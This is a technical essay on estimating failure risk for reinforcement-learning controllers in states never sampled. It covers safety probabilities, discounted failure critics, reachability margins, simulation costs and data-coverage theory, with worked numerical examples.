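# Estimating risk in states a learning system has never sampled

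## Risk estimates and states that were never sampled

Reinforcement learning is a method of building controllers by trial and error. A program acts on a machine, or on a simulation of one, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the behaviour comes from a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. Anyone using such a controller near people or expensive equipment needs to know how likely it is to fail, often in situations it has never been in or over periods longer than anyone has watched it. Past runs do not measure this risk directly, and the indirect methods of estimating it rely on quite different assumptions.

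### Basic terms

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and heading, or a robot arm's joint angles and perhaps a camera image. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose its action in each state. The next state depends on the current state, the action and, in nearly every real machine, random effects such as sensor noise, a gust or a slippery floor. A *run*, or *trajectory*, is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

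*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines failure using a *safe set* of acceptable states, for instance all the states in which a robot is not in collision with anything. A run that leaves the safe set has failed, even if it returns a moment later. The *horizon* is the length of time over which safety is assessed. The *safety probability* is the chance of staying in the safe set for the whole horizon, and *risk* is one minus that chance. Both depend on the starting state, the policy and the horizon, so a statement about a robot's risk means little unless it specifies all three.

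The horizon has to be finite because, as Jang and colleagues point out, the chance of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state, unless some policy can make the system safe with certainty. A measure that is zero everywhere can't be used to distinguish good states from bad ones.

In reinforcement learning, a *value function* gives the total future reward to expect under a policy, starting from a given state or from a given state and first action. A *critic* is a network that estimates these values. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) describes a critic that estimates the value of state-action pairs under the current policy, and an actor that uses those estimates to look for a better policy. Critics usually learn by *temporal-difference learning*, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as a rule derived from dynamic programming.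 The critic moves its estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. A *safety critic* estimates risk or safety instead of reward.

### Who needs the number

Risk estimates are used most directly in a *safety filter*, a component that sits between a controller and the machine and changes an action only when it looks dangerous. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes one for robots that learn on real hardware. The task policy proposes an action, and a safety critic estimates the chance of a later violation. If that estimate is too high, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to a safer state. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy beforehand on demonstrations in which people backed the robot out of near-failures. In two simulated tasks and one real one, plugging in a USB connector, the system had 13.4 to 57.1 per cent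 fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods. This is good evidence that the filter is useful, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are right, since a filter can intervene at the right moments even if its estimates are badly scaled. *SEVI* also offers no guarantee of zero violations.

The same system is also an example of *safe exploration*, in which a learning robot has to try new things and somebody has to decide which of them are too dangerous. Risk estimates can also be used for planning. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) assume that some failures of household robots are inevitable, and have the robot plan its motion around the probability and severity of hitting a person, a pet or an object after something breaks.

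Before a driverless car or an aircraft is released, testers want to know whether its failure probability is below some very small limit. They can't determine this from a score that only rises as the system gets safer. Jang and colleagues similarly complain that many learned safety critics used in filters produce a margin or barrier score with no fixed relation to the actual probability of failure, and that controllers relying on these critics tend to become overcautious.

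### A system with a known answer

It helps to have one system for which the exact risk is known. Take a point at distance a from a hazard. It drifts away from the hazard at speed 1, while random noise pushes it back and forth, rather like a boat leaving a quay in gusty wind. The noise is Brownian motion of unit strength, meaning that over a time t it adds a normally distributed displacement with mean zero and standard deviation √t. Touching the hazard at any moment is a failure. The chance that this happens within the horizon T is

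Φ((−T−a)/√T) + exp(−2a) Φ((T−a)/√T)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−2) is about 0.023. The term exp(−2a) is e raised to the power −2a.

The first term is the chance that the point, if nothing stopped it, would be on the wrong side of the hazard at time T. The second is the chance that it touched the hazard earlier but had drifted back to the safe side by then. From a=3 with T=10, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.00245, so someone who looked only at where each run ended would miss about 99 in every 100 failures.

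The formula is old and appears in several fields. Vrins and Brigo (2026), in *Exact calibration of structural models via time-change*, use it in credit risk, where a company defaults once its value falls to a barrier set by its debts. The expression above is one minus their survival probability, with the drift set to 1 and the barrier a distance a below the start. They also note that dividing the drift and the distance by the noise strength reduces other cases to the one with unit noise. Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, test their risk estimator on the same kind of motion, with the point drifting towards a boundary, because it has an exact answer to compare against.

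As T grows, the risk levels off at exp(−2a), the chance of ever reaching the hazard. Monthus and Mazzolo (2022) derive this limit in *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition*. Drift grows in proportion to time and noise only with its square root, so a point that survives the early period will probably never reach the hazard. This makes the example easier than the situation of most robots, which keep working near their hazards.

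### Three ways to be unsampled

Suppose now that nobody knows the formula and the only information is a collection of runs. Every run began at a distance of 4 or more from the hazard, never came closer than 2, and lasted one time unit. The policy steered away from the hazard in all of them. This collection has three gaps.

One case is a *region never visited*. No run contains a state at distance 1. The risk over ten time units is 0.00033 from distance 4 and 0.135 from distance 1, about 400 times as high. The unvisited states here are also the dangerous ones, which is common because a sensible operator keeps the machine away from them.

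Another gap is an *action never tried*. The machine may have been in a state many times and always done the same thing there. If the controller in the example keeps steering towards the hazard at speed 1, the risk from a=3 over ten time units is 0.99, compared with 0.0025 if it steers away. Many visits to the state do not help in estimating the higher risk if the controller always steered away. For this reason, Shithil and Liu made their filter hand over to the recovery policy whenever the critic has too little evidence about an action, even if the predicted risk is low. They warn that a safety estimate may degrade for combinations of state and action that are rare in the earlier data, and that learned models of the dynamics can give optimistic predictions in unfamiliar regions, so that unsafe actions are classified as safe.

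The last gap is a *remaining time longer than any run*. The state and the action may both be familiar, but every recording stops after one time unit and we need the risk over ten. From a=3, the risk is about 0.000088 over T=1 and about 0.0025 over T=10. Multiplying the first figure by ten gives 0.00088, which is too low by a factor of 2.8.

The reason is that failures take time to develop. When a point drifts towards a hazard, the average time to reach it is the distance divided by the speed, as *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) reports. For a point drifting away, the density of hitting times that Monthus and Mazzolo give has the same shape but is smaller by the factor exp(−2a). So the few points that do fail from a=3 take three time units on average, and only 3.6 per cent of all eventual failures happen within the first unit. No standard correction will fix this,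 since the error can also go the other way. Multiplying the ten-unit risk by ten to estimate the hundred-unit risk gives 0.025, which is ten times too high because almost every failure that was going to happen has happened by T=10.

Risk over a longer period can be estimated more carefully by joining short runs, starting each one where the previous one stopped. This is valid when the next state depends only on the present state and action. But it requires runs from wherever the earlier ones end, including the rare ones that end close to the hazard, so short runs are not enough if they leave some of those states unvisited. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) tries to get around this by training on runs of 1 or 1.5 time units and using a risk equation to extend the estimate to a horizon of 2. The risk equation is a differential equation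 that the safety probability must satisfy when the laws of motion are known. The paper contrasts this method with ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which "demands sufficient data coverage". Coverage is how well the recorded states and actions include those on which the estimate depends.

### What plain simulation costs

An alternative is to simulate the missing runs. If a simulator exists, one can start it in the state of interest, run it many times for the full horizon, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Beck and Zuev (2015) write in *Rare Event Simulation* that this method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is robust and that its accuracy does not depend on how many dimensions the problem has or how irregular the set of failures is.

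Small risks take many runs to estimate accurately. With N runs and a true risk p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1−p)/(Np)). This relative error matters more than the absolute error, because an error of 0.001 is minor when the risk is 0.3 but is 25 times the risk itself when the risk is 0.00004. For small p, a relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100/p runs, enough to observe about 100 failures.

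Estimating the risk from a=3 with T=10 takes about 40,000 runs. From a=5, the risk over the same horizon is about 0.000044, and estimating it takes 2.3 million runs. Short horizons can also require many runs. Estimating the risk from a=3 over a single time unit takes 1.1 million runs because so few of them fail, and this adds up to more simulated time than the ten-unit estimate requires.

Even these figures provide only a standard error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), which covers safety-critical systems whose inner workings the tester cannot see, gives a number of runs that is enough to keep the estimate within a chosen fraction of the truth with a chosen confidence. About 2,000/p runs, or some 46 million from a=5, are enough to come within 10 per cent of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. This condition is deliberately cautious, and fewer runs would normally be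 enough.

When there are too few runs, usually none of them fail. Ten thousand runs from a=5 contain no failure about 64 per cent of the time, and the plain estimate is then zero. Beck and Zuev describe a Bayesian version that starts by treating every value of p as equally plausible. After ten thousand runs without a failure, its average estimate is 0.0001, more than twice the true risk. This is better than zero, but it depends only on the number of runs, so it would be the same for any system that had run ten thousand times without failing.

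Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of simulation runs needed. It steers the simulation towards failures and then corrects the estimate for that bias. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that with good methods of this type, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, rather than with 1/p as in plain simulation. But these methods need some idea of where the failures are. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal way to steer depends on the probability being estimated, and that a poor choice can give a very poor estimate.

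All of these runs estimate the risk from only one starting state. Wang and colleagues list among the main obstacles that each point of interest needs its own simulation, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of points. The state of a six-joint arm has twelve numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a coarse grid with ten values for each number has a trillion starting states. The risk also changes when the policy changes, and a controller that is still learning changes its policy constantly. On real hardware, the hundred failures behind each estimate are actual crashes.

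Most of the states that a safety filter or a tester might need to evaluate will never have runs of their own. A trained critic will still return a risk estimate for each, because a neural network produces an output for any input. What would justify trusting the estimate for a state without runs?

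## Writing risk as a value that reinforcement learning can estimate

Researchers have trained safety critics to estimate several quantities that are easy to confuse, and judging an estimate requires knowing which quantity it refers to. In the small example below, the same state has a risk of 0.044 over three steps and a discounted risk of 0.165, and it counts as unsafe in the worst case. The safety probability is the most direct choice, but it does not have the form that reinforcement learning requires.

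### Why adding rewards gives the wrong number

Mark each step of a run with a 1 if the state is in the safe set and a 0 if it isn't. The product of the marks is 1 for a run that stayed safe throughout and 0 for any other. The safety probability is the average of this product:

Ψ(τ, x) = E[m₀ × m₁ × … × m_N]

Here x is the starting state, τ is the horizon, N is the number of steps in the horizon, m_k is the mark at step k, and E is the average over all runs that could follow.

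Reinforcement learning adds rewards instead of multiplying them, so giving a reward of 1 for each safe step measures how long runs last, not the probability that they stay safe throughout. Suppose one controller crashes at the first of ten steps in a tenth of its runs and is otherwise safe, while another always crashes at the tenth step. Both average nine safe steps, but their safety probabilities are 0.9 and zero. The usual way to constrain a learning system, limiting the expected total penalty for violations, has a related weakness. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that a policy can meet such a limit while individual runs still break the safety rule.

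Logarithms turn products into sums, but they don't solve the problem, as a machine with three conditions (*far*, *near* and *crashed*) shows. From far, it stays far with probability 0.9 and moves to near with probability 0.1. From near, it returns to far with probability 0.5, stays near with probability 0.3 and crashes with probability 0.2.

If we take the logarithm of each run's product, every crash contributes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so the average is minus infinity for any policy that has any chance of failing. The logarithm of the safety probability itself is a sum, but each term is the logarithm of the chance that a step is safe *given that all earlier steps were*. Hoshino and Nakahira note that such a term cannot serve as a reward because it is not a function of the current state. For example, the chance of surviving the second step after surviving the first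 is 0.925 for runs that start near and 0.98 for runs that start far. Both figures are averages over where the survivors might be, while a machine that is currently near has a 0.8 chance of surviving its next step, however it got there.

### Adding a clock and paying once

Hoshino and Nakahira add a single number to the critic's input, the remaining time, which starts at τ and falls by the step length Δt at each step. One could instead give the critic the entire history of the run, but its input would then grow with every step.

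Failure is also *absorbing* in this model. Once the state leaves the safe set, the run stays failed, whatever the real machine would do next. The reward is zero at every step except the last one within the horizon, when less than one step length of time remains. The reward at that step is 1 if the system has not failed.

The expected total reward now equals the safety probability. A run that stays safe collects a reward of 1 at the last step. A run that fails, even at the last step, is in the absorbing failed state when the reward is given, so it collects 0. The total reward of every run therefore equals the product of its marks, so the two have the same average. The absorbing state takes the place of the multiplication, because a run with a single mark of zero stays in that state until the end.

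We can work out the values backwards from the end of the horizon. With no steps left, far and near are both worth 1 and crashed is worth 0. With more steps left, a state's value is the average value, weighted by probability, of the states that can follow it with one fewer step left. For near with two steps left, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74.

| Steps left | Safety probability from far | Safety probability from near |
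|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.712 |

Adding the crash probabilities for each step gives the same answer. Starting in the near state, the machine crashes at the first step with probability 0.2, at the second with 0.06 and at the third with 0.028. The total is 0.288, which is one minus 0.712.

Without the absorbing state, a run that left the safe set and came back in time would still receive the reward. In the earlier example of a point drifting away from a hazard, nearly all the failed runs would receive it.

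A smaller error of the same type remains, because the marks only record where the system is at each step, and a run can touch the hazard between steps without being recorded as a failure. By a standard approximation for random walks, checking the drifting point every 0.1 time units misses about 30 per cent of failures from distance 3, and checking every 0.001 misses about 4 per cent. Hoshino and Nakahira reasonably assume that the stepwise probability approaches the continuous one as the steps shrink, but a critic trained on coarse recordings will still underestimate the risk.

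The same technique works for tasks with a goal. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026), Hoshino and Nakahira estimate the chance of reaching a target before entering a forbidden region. They make both sets absorbing and give a reward to runs that are in the target when time runs out. They note that each run can receive at most one reward, so the total stays between 0 and 1 without *discounting*, which means giving less weight to later rewards.

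### What a single reward costs

The conversion is exact, but it makes learning harder. Temporal-difference learning carries information back one step at a time. If a critic for the three-condition machine starts with every value at zero, the first round of updates corrects the values with no steps left, the second corrects those with one step left, and so on. Ten seconds of control at a hundred steps per second needs a thousand rounds, and an error made near the end can spread to all the earlier values. Training on the outcomes of complete runs avoids this step-by-step process, but it needs runs that last the whole horizon.

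When failures are rare, the training loss also hardly distinguishes a critic that predicts the correct risk from one that predicts no risk. From distance 3, the drifting point fails within ten time units in about one run in 400. A critic that always predicts a safety probability of 1 has a mean squared error of 0.00250, while the correct prediction, 0.9975, has an error of 0.00249.

Engineers often deal with sparse rewards by *reward shaping*, which here would mean adding a small bonus for staying away from the edge of the safe set. The bonus can speed up learning, but the total reward is then no longer a probability. Hoshino and Nakahira reported that ordinary deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each available action, often failed to find a safe policy from the zero-or-one rewards alone. This is part of their argument for adding a risk equation.

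### Discounted failure critics

Earlier safety critics had no clock. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to satisfy

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A failure k steps ahead counts as γ to the power k. They introduced the discount to limit how far back the signal from a failure travels. *Recovery RL* (2020) adopts the same quantity and calls it the discounted future probability of constraint violation. Hoshino and Nakahira describe both methods as learning violation probabilities with a horizon of one step, but this is too narrow, since the equation also counts later failures.

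For the three-condition machine, these quantities differ a good deal:

| Quantity | From far | From near |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing at the next step | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chance of failing within three steps | 0.044 | 0.288 |
| Discounted failure, γ = 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.348 |
| Discounted failure, γ = 0.99 | 0.710 | 0.781 |
| Chance of ever failing | 1 | 1 |

The discounted value has an exact meaning when the discount factor is read as the probability that an episode continues at each step, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) do in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. A discounted failure critic then estimates the chance of failing before a random stopping time. With γ = 0.9, the episode lasts nine more steps on average.

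This would suit a machine whose jobs end at random. It is of little use for a fixed horizon, because it mixes the timing of failures with their probability. With γ = 0.9, a state from which failure is certain at the eleventh step has a value just over 0.31, and so does a state with a 35 per cent chance of failure at the next step and none afterwards. Over ten steps, the first state has no risk and the second has a risk of 0.35.

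The choice of γ also affects how people set thresholds. Srinivasan and colleagues reject any action whose estimated value is above a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, the machine above would count as safe enough in both conditions when γ is 0.9 and in neither when γ is 0.99.

### The worst-case margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, does not use probabilities. It starts from a *margin* g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) The *worst-case margin* V(s) is the smallest margin that occurs at any later time if the controller acts as well as possible and a disturbance, within fixed bounds, acts as badly as possible. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance respond to each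 action. If V(s) is zero or more, the controller can keep the system safe against any disturbance within the bounds.

A value of 0.5 here means a worst-case margin of half a metre, not a 50 per cent probability.

The worst-case answer depends heavily on the bounds assumed for the disturbance. Suppose the drifting point moves away from its hazard at speed 1, and replace the random noise with a wind that can push it back at any speed up to w. If w is 0.99, the point never gets closer than where it started, so every starting distance is safe, but if w is 1.01, the wind can drive it into the hazard from any distance. With random noise, the probability of reaching the hazard changes gradually with distance. Brownian noise has no largest push, so any bound chosen to represent it is partly arbitrary. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn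 that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative when the disturbances are random.

Ganai and colleagues also report that the traditional way of computing these values, on a grid of states, has been practical for at most six dimensions. Learning is the obvious alternative. Leaving out the disturbance for simplicity, the undiscounted value satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

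In words, the worst margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the worst future margin under the best action. The equation also has false solutions. For example, if no margin is ever below −100, a critic that outputs −100 everywhere satisfies it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

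V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Each update now shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. That answer differs from the original one, and the difference can matter.

A cart without brakes rolls towards a line at one metre per step and comes to rest half a metre beyond it. From 2.5 metres away, its margins are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The true worst-case margin is −0.5 at every step, because nothing can stop the cart before the line. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −0.40 at half a metre, −0.21 at 1.5 metres and +0.06 at 2.5 metres. The positive value at 2.5 metres wrongly indicates that the cart is safe when a crash is certain, even if the critic has no learning error. With γ = 0.99, the value there is −0.44, which has the right sign.

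Raising γ towards 1 therefore brings back the true answer but weakens the property that made learning stable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, try to separate these effects. Their critic learns from the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, and only sometimes uses its own estimate of what follows. One setting then controls the length of the lookahead, and another keeps the updates stable. Their method outperformed the one-step discounted one on humanoid robots.

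*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) discounts the margin itself, multiplying it by a factor that shrinks with time. The factor is positive, so a failure's margin stays negative however far off the failure is. In the cart example, with a factor of 0.9 per step, the value from 2.5 metres would be −0.36. With no time limit, however, every state that can stay safe forever has a value of zero, because a bounded margin shrinks towards zero when discounted for long enough. A negative value still indicates failure, but the value no longer shows whether a safe state is comfortable or tight.

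Random dynamics also make the value easy to misread. The equations of Rao and colleagues average over random next states as well as allowing for a worst disturbance, so the result is neither a probability nor a worst case. Suppose a machine with a margin of one metre will stay at that margin with probability 0.9, and otherwise end up permanently one metre inside an obstacle. The average of the two outcomes is 0.8, which is well above zero even though the state carries a 10 per cent risk.

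### Choosing the number to estimate

Showing that a machine fails in fewer than one mission in ten thousand requires a probability of failure over a stated horizon. A probability is also the better choice when disturbances have no credible bound, or when some risk is acceptable in exchange for completing the task. The worst-case margin makes more sense when engineers can justify a bound on disturbances, such as the strongest wind in which a drone may fly, and want no failures within it.

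The margin has a practical advantage in training because every recorded state has one. Two runs that pass a centimetre and a metre from a wall earn the same reward under the probability construction, but the first has a smaller margin, which shows that it was a near miss.

A margin critic also remains useful when failure is unavoidable. Every action then has a failure probability of 1, but some failures are worse than others. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a discounted margin critic to choose the action with the least predicted peak harm. When pushed hard, their humanoid robot stops trying to keep its balance and falls away from a person nearby. In their walking task, the robot with the safety filter had a 99.95 per cent safety rate and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without the filter. They describe the critic's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate,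 because of learning errors and the discount.

Whichever risk measure is used, its value depends on the policy being followed. Someone testing a finished controller needs the risk under that controller. A safety filter has to determine whether a good enough recovery is still possible, so it needs the risk under the safest available policy. The set of states that one policy keeps safe is never larger than the set that some policy could keep safe, and it may be much smaller. A critic trained for the safest policy can therefore underestimate the risk of another policy, just as the drifting point's low risk would be wrong for a controller that steers towards the hazard.

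Mixed data can cause the opposite error. Srinivasan and colleagues found that if the recordings include an early, reckless policy, a cautious action can look dangerous because of what that policy did next. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which it had already screened the actions. Its estimates describe the screened policy, which lies somewhere between the original controller and the safest possible one.

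Estimating the safest policy's probability of staying safe requires taking the largest learned value over the available actions at each step. Because learned values contain errors, the maximum tends to select actions whose values are too high, which makes the machine look safer than it is. Hoshino and Nakahira's 2026 method reduces this bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Estimating the probability for a fixed policy doesn't require a maximum, which is a good reason to do that instead when the controller is already final.

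## Checking whether the data cover the states that matter

A critic can learn the risk over an hour from recordings that last a second. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next, so each recorded step is a complete training example. If neither the dynamics nor the policy depends on the remaining time, the same step can train the critic for every remaining time. But the method needs a good estimate for every state that can come next.

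*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows how much data this saves by comparing it with importance weighting. That method weights each recorded run by the probability of its actions under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policy that produced the data. The paper's example is a system with one state and two actions, recorded while a policy chose between the actions at random. Suppose we want to evaluate a policy that always takes the first action, over 20 steps. Only about one recorded run in a million takes the first action at every step, and all the others have a weight of zero. Yet a few dozen records of the first action would be enough to learn what it does.

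Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. They treat fitted-Q evaluation as the theoretical version of temporal-difference learning. It avoids the curse by fitting a function to one-step targets, recomputing the targets from the fitted function, and repeating. The data then have to cover the states and actions that the policy reaches, which is much easier than covering its whole runs. Recordings made by careful operators often don't cover even those states and actions.

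### How one gap spreads

Suppose half the runs from state A go to state B, and the other half go somewhere with no risk. Nobody has recorded any data from B. The machine fails in 40 per cent of runs from B, but the network's estimate is 1 per cent. The estimate for A is then 0.5 per cent, while the true risk is 20 per cent.

More data from A do not help. With 10,000 records, the share of steps that lead to B will usually be between 49 and 51 per cent, so the estimate for A will be between 0.49 and 0.51 per cent, which is precise but forty times too low. This error does not raise the training loss, because the loss measures only whether the estimate for A agrees with the estimates one step later, and it does.

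Without discounting, the error does not shrink as it carries back to earlier states. A state that always leads to A gets the same 0.5 per cent, even if it comes fifty steps earlier. A discount of 0.9 per step would reduce the error over those fifty steps to about one two-hundredth of its size, but it would reduce the contribution of a real failure just as much.

The local error at a state is the critic's estimate there minus the average of its estimates one step later, counting a failure as 1. For a fixed policy, the error at the start of a run exactly equals the sum, over all steps in the horizon, of the average local error in the states that the policy reaches. If the estimates after B are right, the local error at B is −39 percentage points. Half the runs from A reach B, so the error at A is −19.5 points, which is the gap between the critic's estimate of 0.5 per cent and the true risk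 of 20 per cent. Training makes the local errors small in the recorded states, but the error at the start depends on the local errors in the states that the policy visits.

### The concentrability coefficient

The *concentrability coefficient* measures the mismatch between those two sets of states. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, describe it informally as the largest possible ratio between the probability that a policy visits a state-action pair and the probability that the pair appears in the data. Here is a small case, for a machine that can be far from a hazard or near it and has two actions:

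| Condition and action | Share of the policy's steps | Share of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, steer away | 0.60 | 0.899 | 0.67 |
| Far, carry on | 0.30 | 0.100 | 3 |
| Near, steer away | 0.08 | 0.001 | 80 |
| Near, carry on | 0.02 | 0 | infinite |

The error at the start is at most the product of the number of steps in the horizon, the coefficient, and the average size of the local errors in the data. Here the coefficient is infinite, so the bound is useless. If a few new recordings raised the last pair's share of the data to 0.0001, the coefficient would be 200.

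*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the corresponding result for finding a good policy. The number of samples that is enough to find one grows in proportion to the best policy's coefficient and to the square of the horizon. If that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that made the recordings.

A risk lies between 0 and 1, so a pair missing from the data can shift the estimate by at most the chance of reaching it. The error can therefore be small even when the coefficient is infinite. But the chance of reaching a pair may be higher than its share of steps suggests. A pair that accounts for two per cent of steps over a horizon of fifty is visited once per run on average.

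Even a coefficient of 1, the best possible, is not very reassuring when failures are rare. Suppose the recordings come from the policy we are evaluating, which enters a dangerous state once in 10,000 steps on average. If those visits are independent, a recording of 5,000 steps will contain none of them about 61 per cent of the time. The critic then has no information about the states that determine the risk, even though the coefficient is still 1.

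### What coverage and a flexible network cannot guarantee

Theorists have asked whether a suitable class of functions could make up for imperfect data, using two conditions on the class. *Realizability* means that the class contains the true value function. *Bellman completeness*, a stronger condition, means that if we take any function in the class and replace each value with the reward plus the average value one step later, the result is also in the class. Without completeness, fitting errors can multiply as they pass from later steps to earlier ones. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the condition to a 2008 analysis by Munos and Szepesvári, and offers a calibration method whose guarantee doesn't require it. A bigger network does not necessarily come closer to completeness, since adding a single function to a class can break it, as Foster,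 Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Wang, Foster and Kakade studied critics that estimate the value of each state and action as a weighted sum of d features. They assumed that the true values have exactly this form for every policy, and that the data cover every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Even under these assumptions, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to evaluate a policy over H steps.

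Their hard case has one state at each step that never appears in the data. With eight features, this state's features are half the sum of those of four recorded states, so its value is twice that of each recorded state. One action leads from all four recorded states to the next step's missing state, so they all inherit any error the critic makes there, and the error doubles with each step back. Over ten steps it grows about a thousandfold, and cancelling it takes about a million times as many samples. A safety critic whose output stays between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand in this way, but its output can end up at 0 or 1 and give no useful information.

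Foster and colleagues showed that poor coverage is not the only problem. In their construction, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the function class has only two functions and contains the true values of all policies. Even so, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as the cube root of the number of states. The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A similar result holds when the data come from policies that someone has actually run, but the number of samples needed then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective horizon.

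Recordings usually contain whole runs, which are more informative than shuffled single steps. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) proves that whole runs make evaluation possible without an exponential number of samples, assuming good coverage, linear values for every policy, and a known recording policy. The bound grows as C⁵H⁷d³/ε², where C is the coefficient and ε the permitted error. For C = 2, H = 10 steps, d = 8 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 16 trillion runs before constants. The bound is probably far from tight, and it doesn't help in planning an experiment. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Jia and others that if the class of value functions is only known to contain the values of the policy under evaluation, the number of runs must grow exponentially with the horizon.

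Finding the safest policy is harder still. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved that realizability, Bellman completeness and good coverage of the best policy are not enough, even together. In their example, two branches have the same value, but the data for one never include the action that achieves it. An algorithm may therefore correctly estimate that a state has a good action without identifying that action. A safety filter with this problem would correctly estimate that recovery is possible but could not determine how to recover. The result doesn't apply to evaluating a fixed policy, where completeness and coverage of all policies are sufficient.

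All these theorems are worst-case results about particular systems on which every method fails, and a robot arm with smooth dynamics may not resemble any of them. But they do rule out a general guarantee for a flexible network, even with good coverage. Poor coverage makes the problem worse, and *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that without a coverage assumption, even completeness cannot guarantee efficient learning.

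### Fitting the data and being wrong elsewhere

Wang, Chern and Nakahira make a related point about risk estimates when the data cover only part of the full set of states and remaining times. According to their Corollary 1, a sufficiently flexible network can match the true risk as closely as we like throughout that part, match the known values on the sampled part of the boundary, and still be wrong by any chosen amount somewhere else.

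The proof changes the true risk function only outside the sampled part of the state space, by adding a ramp that rises with distance from the sampled part and reaches the chosen error at the farthest point. The modified function is continuous, and a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so some network follows it closely. If the network's output has to lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1, but the ramp can still push the function towards the wrong end of the range. More data from the sampled part make no difference, because the modified function equals the true risk there.

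The corollary proves that such a network exists, but it does not show that training would find it or how large the error usually is. Wang, Chern and Nakahira conclude that fitting samples alone cannot solve risk estimation, which is more than the corollary supports. In their test, a plain network trained on part of the region had an average error of only 0.015 over the whole region.

However, even an ordinary extrapolation can badly underestimate risk. In the earlier example, the point drifts away from its hazard at speed 1, with a horizon of ten time units, and its risk at distance 2 is 0.018. A critic that is exactly right at distances of 2 and more, but uses that same value at all shorter distances, gives 0.018 at distance 1, where the true risk is 0.135.

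### Why maximising picks out untried actions

Picking the action with the highest estimated value tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. This does the most harm when some actions are untried, because no data limit the errors in their estimates.

Suppose a machine has one familiar action with a true safety probability of 0.95, which the critic estimates well, and ten untried actions with a true safety probability of 0.90. Suppose also that the errors in the estimates for the untried actions are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.977 on average, which implies a risk of 2.3 per cent when the true risk is 10 per cent. The critic will therefore usually rate an untried action as safer than the familiar one. It then uses the highest estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, where taking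 another maximum may add to the error.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) identified this problem in deep reinforcement learning and called the underlying mistake *extrapolation error*. A system that keeps learning on a machine will try the overrated action, find that it does badly and lower the estimate, but a system learning from a fixed set of recordings can't make that correction. Later methods often deliberately lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

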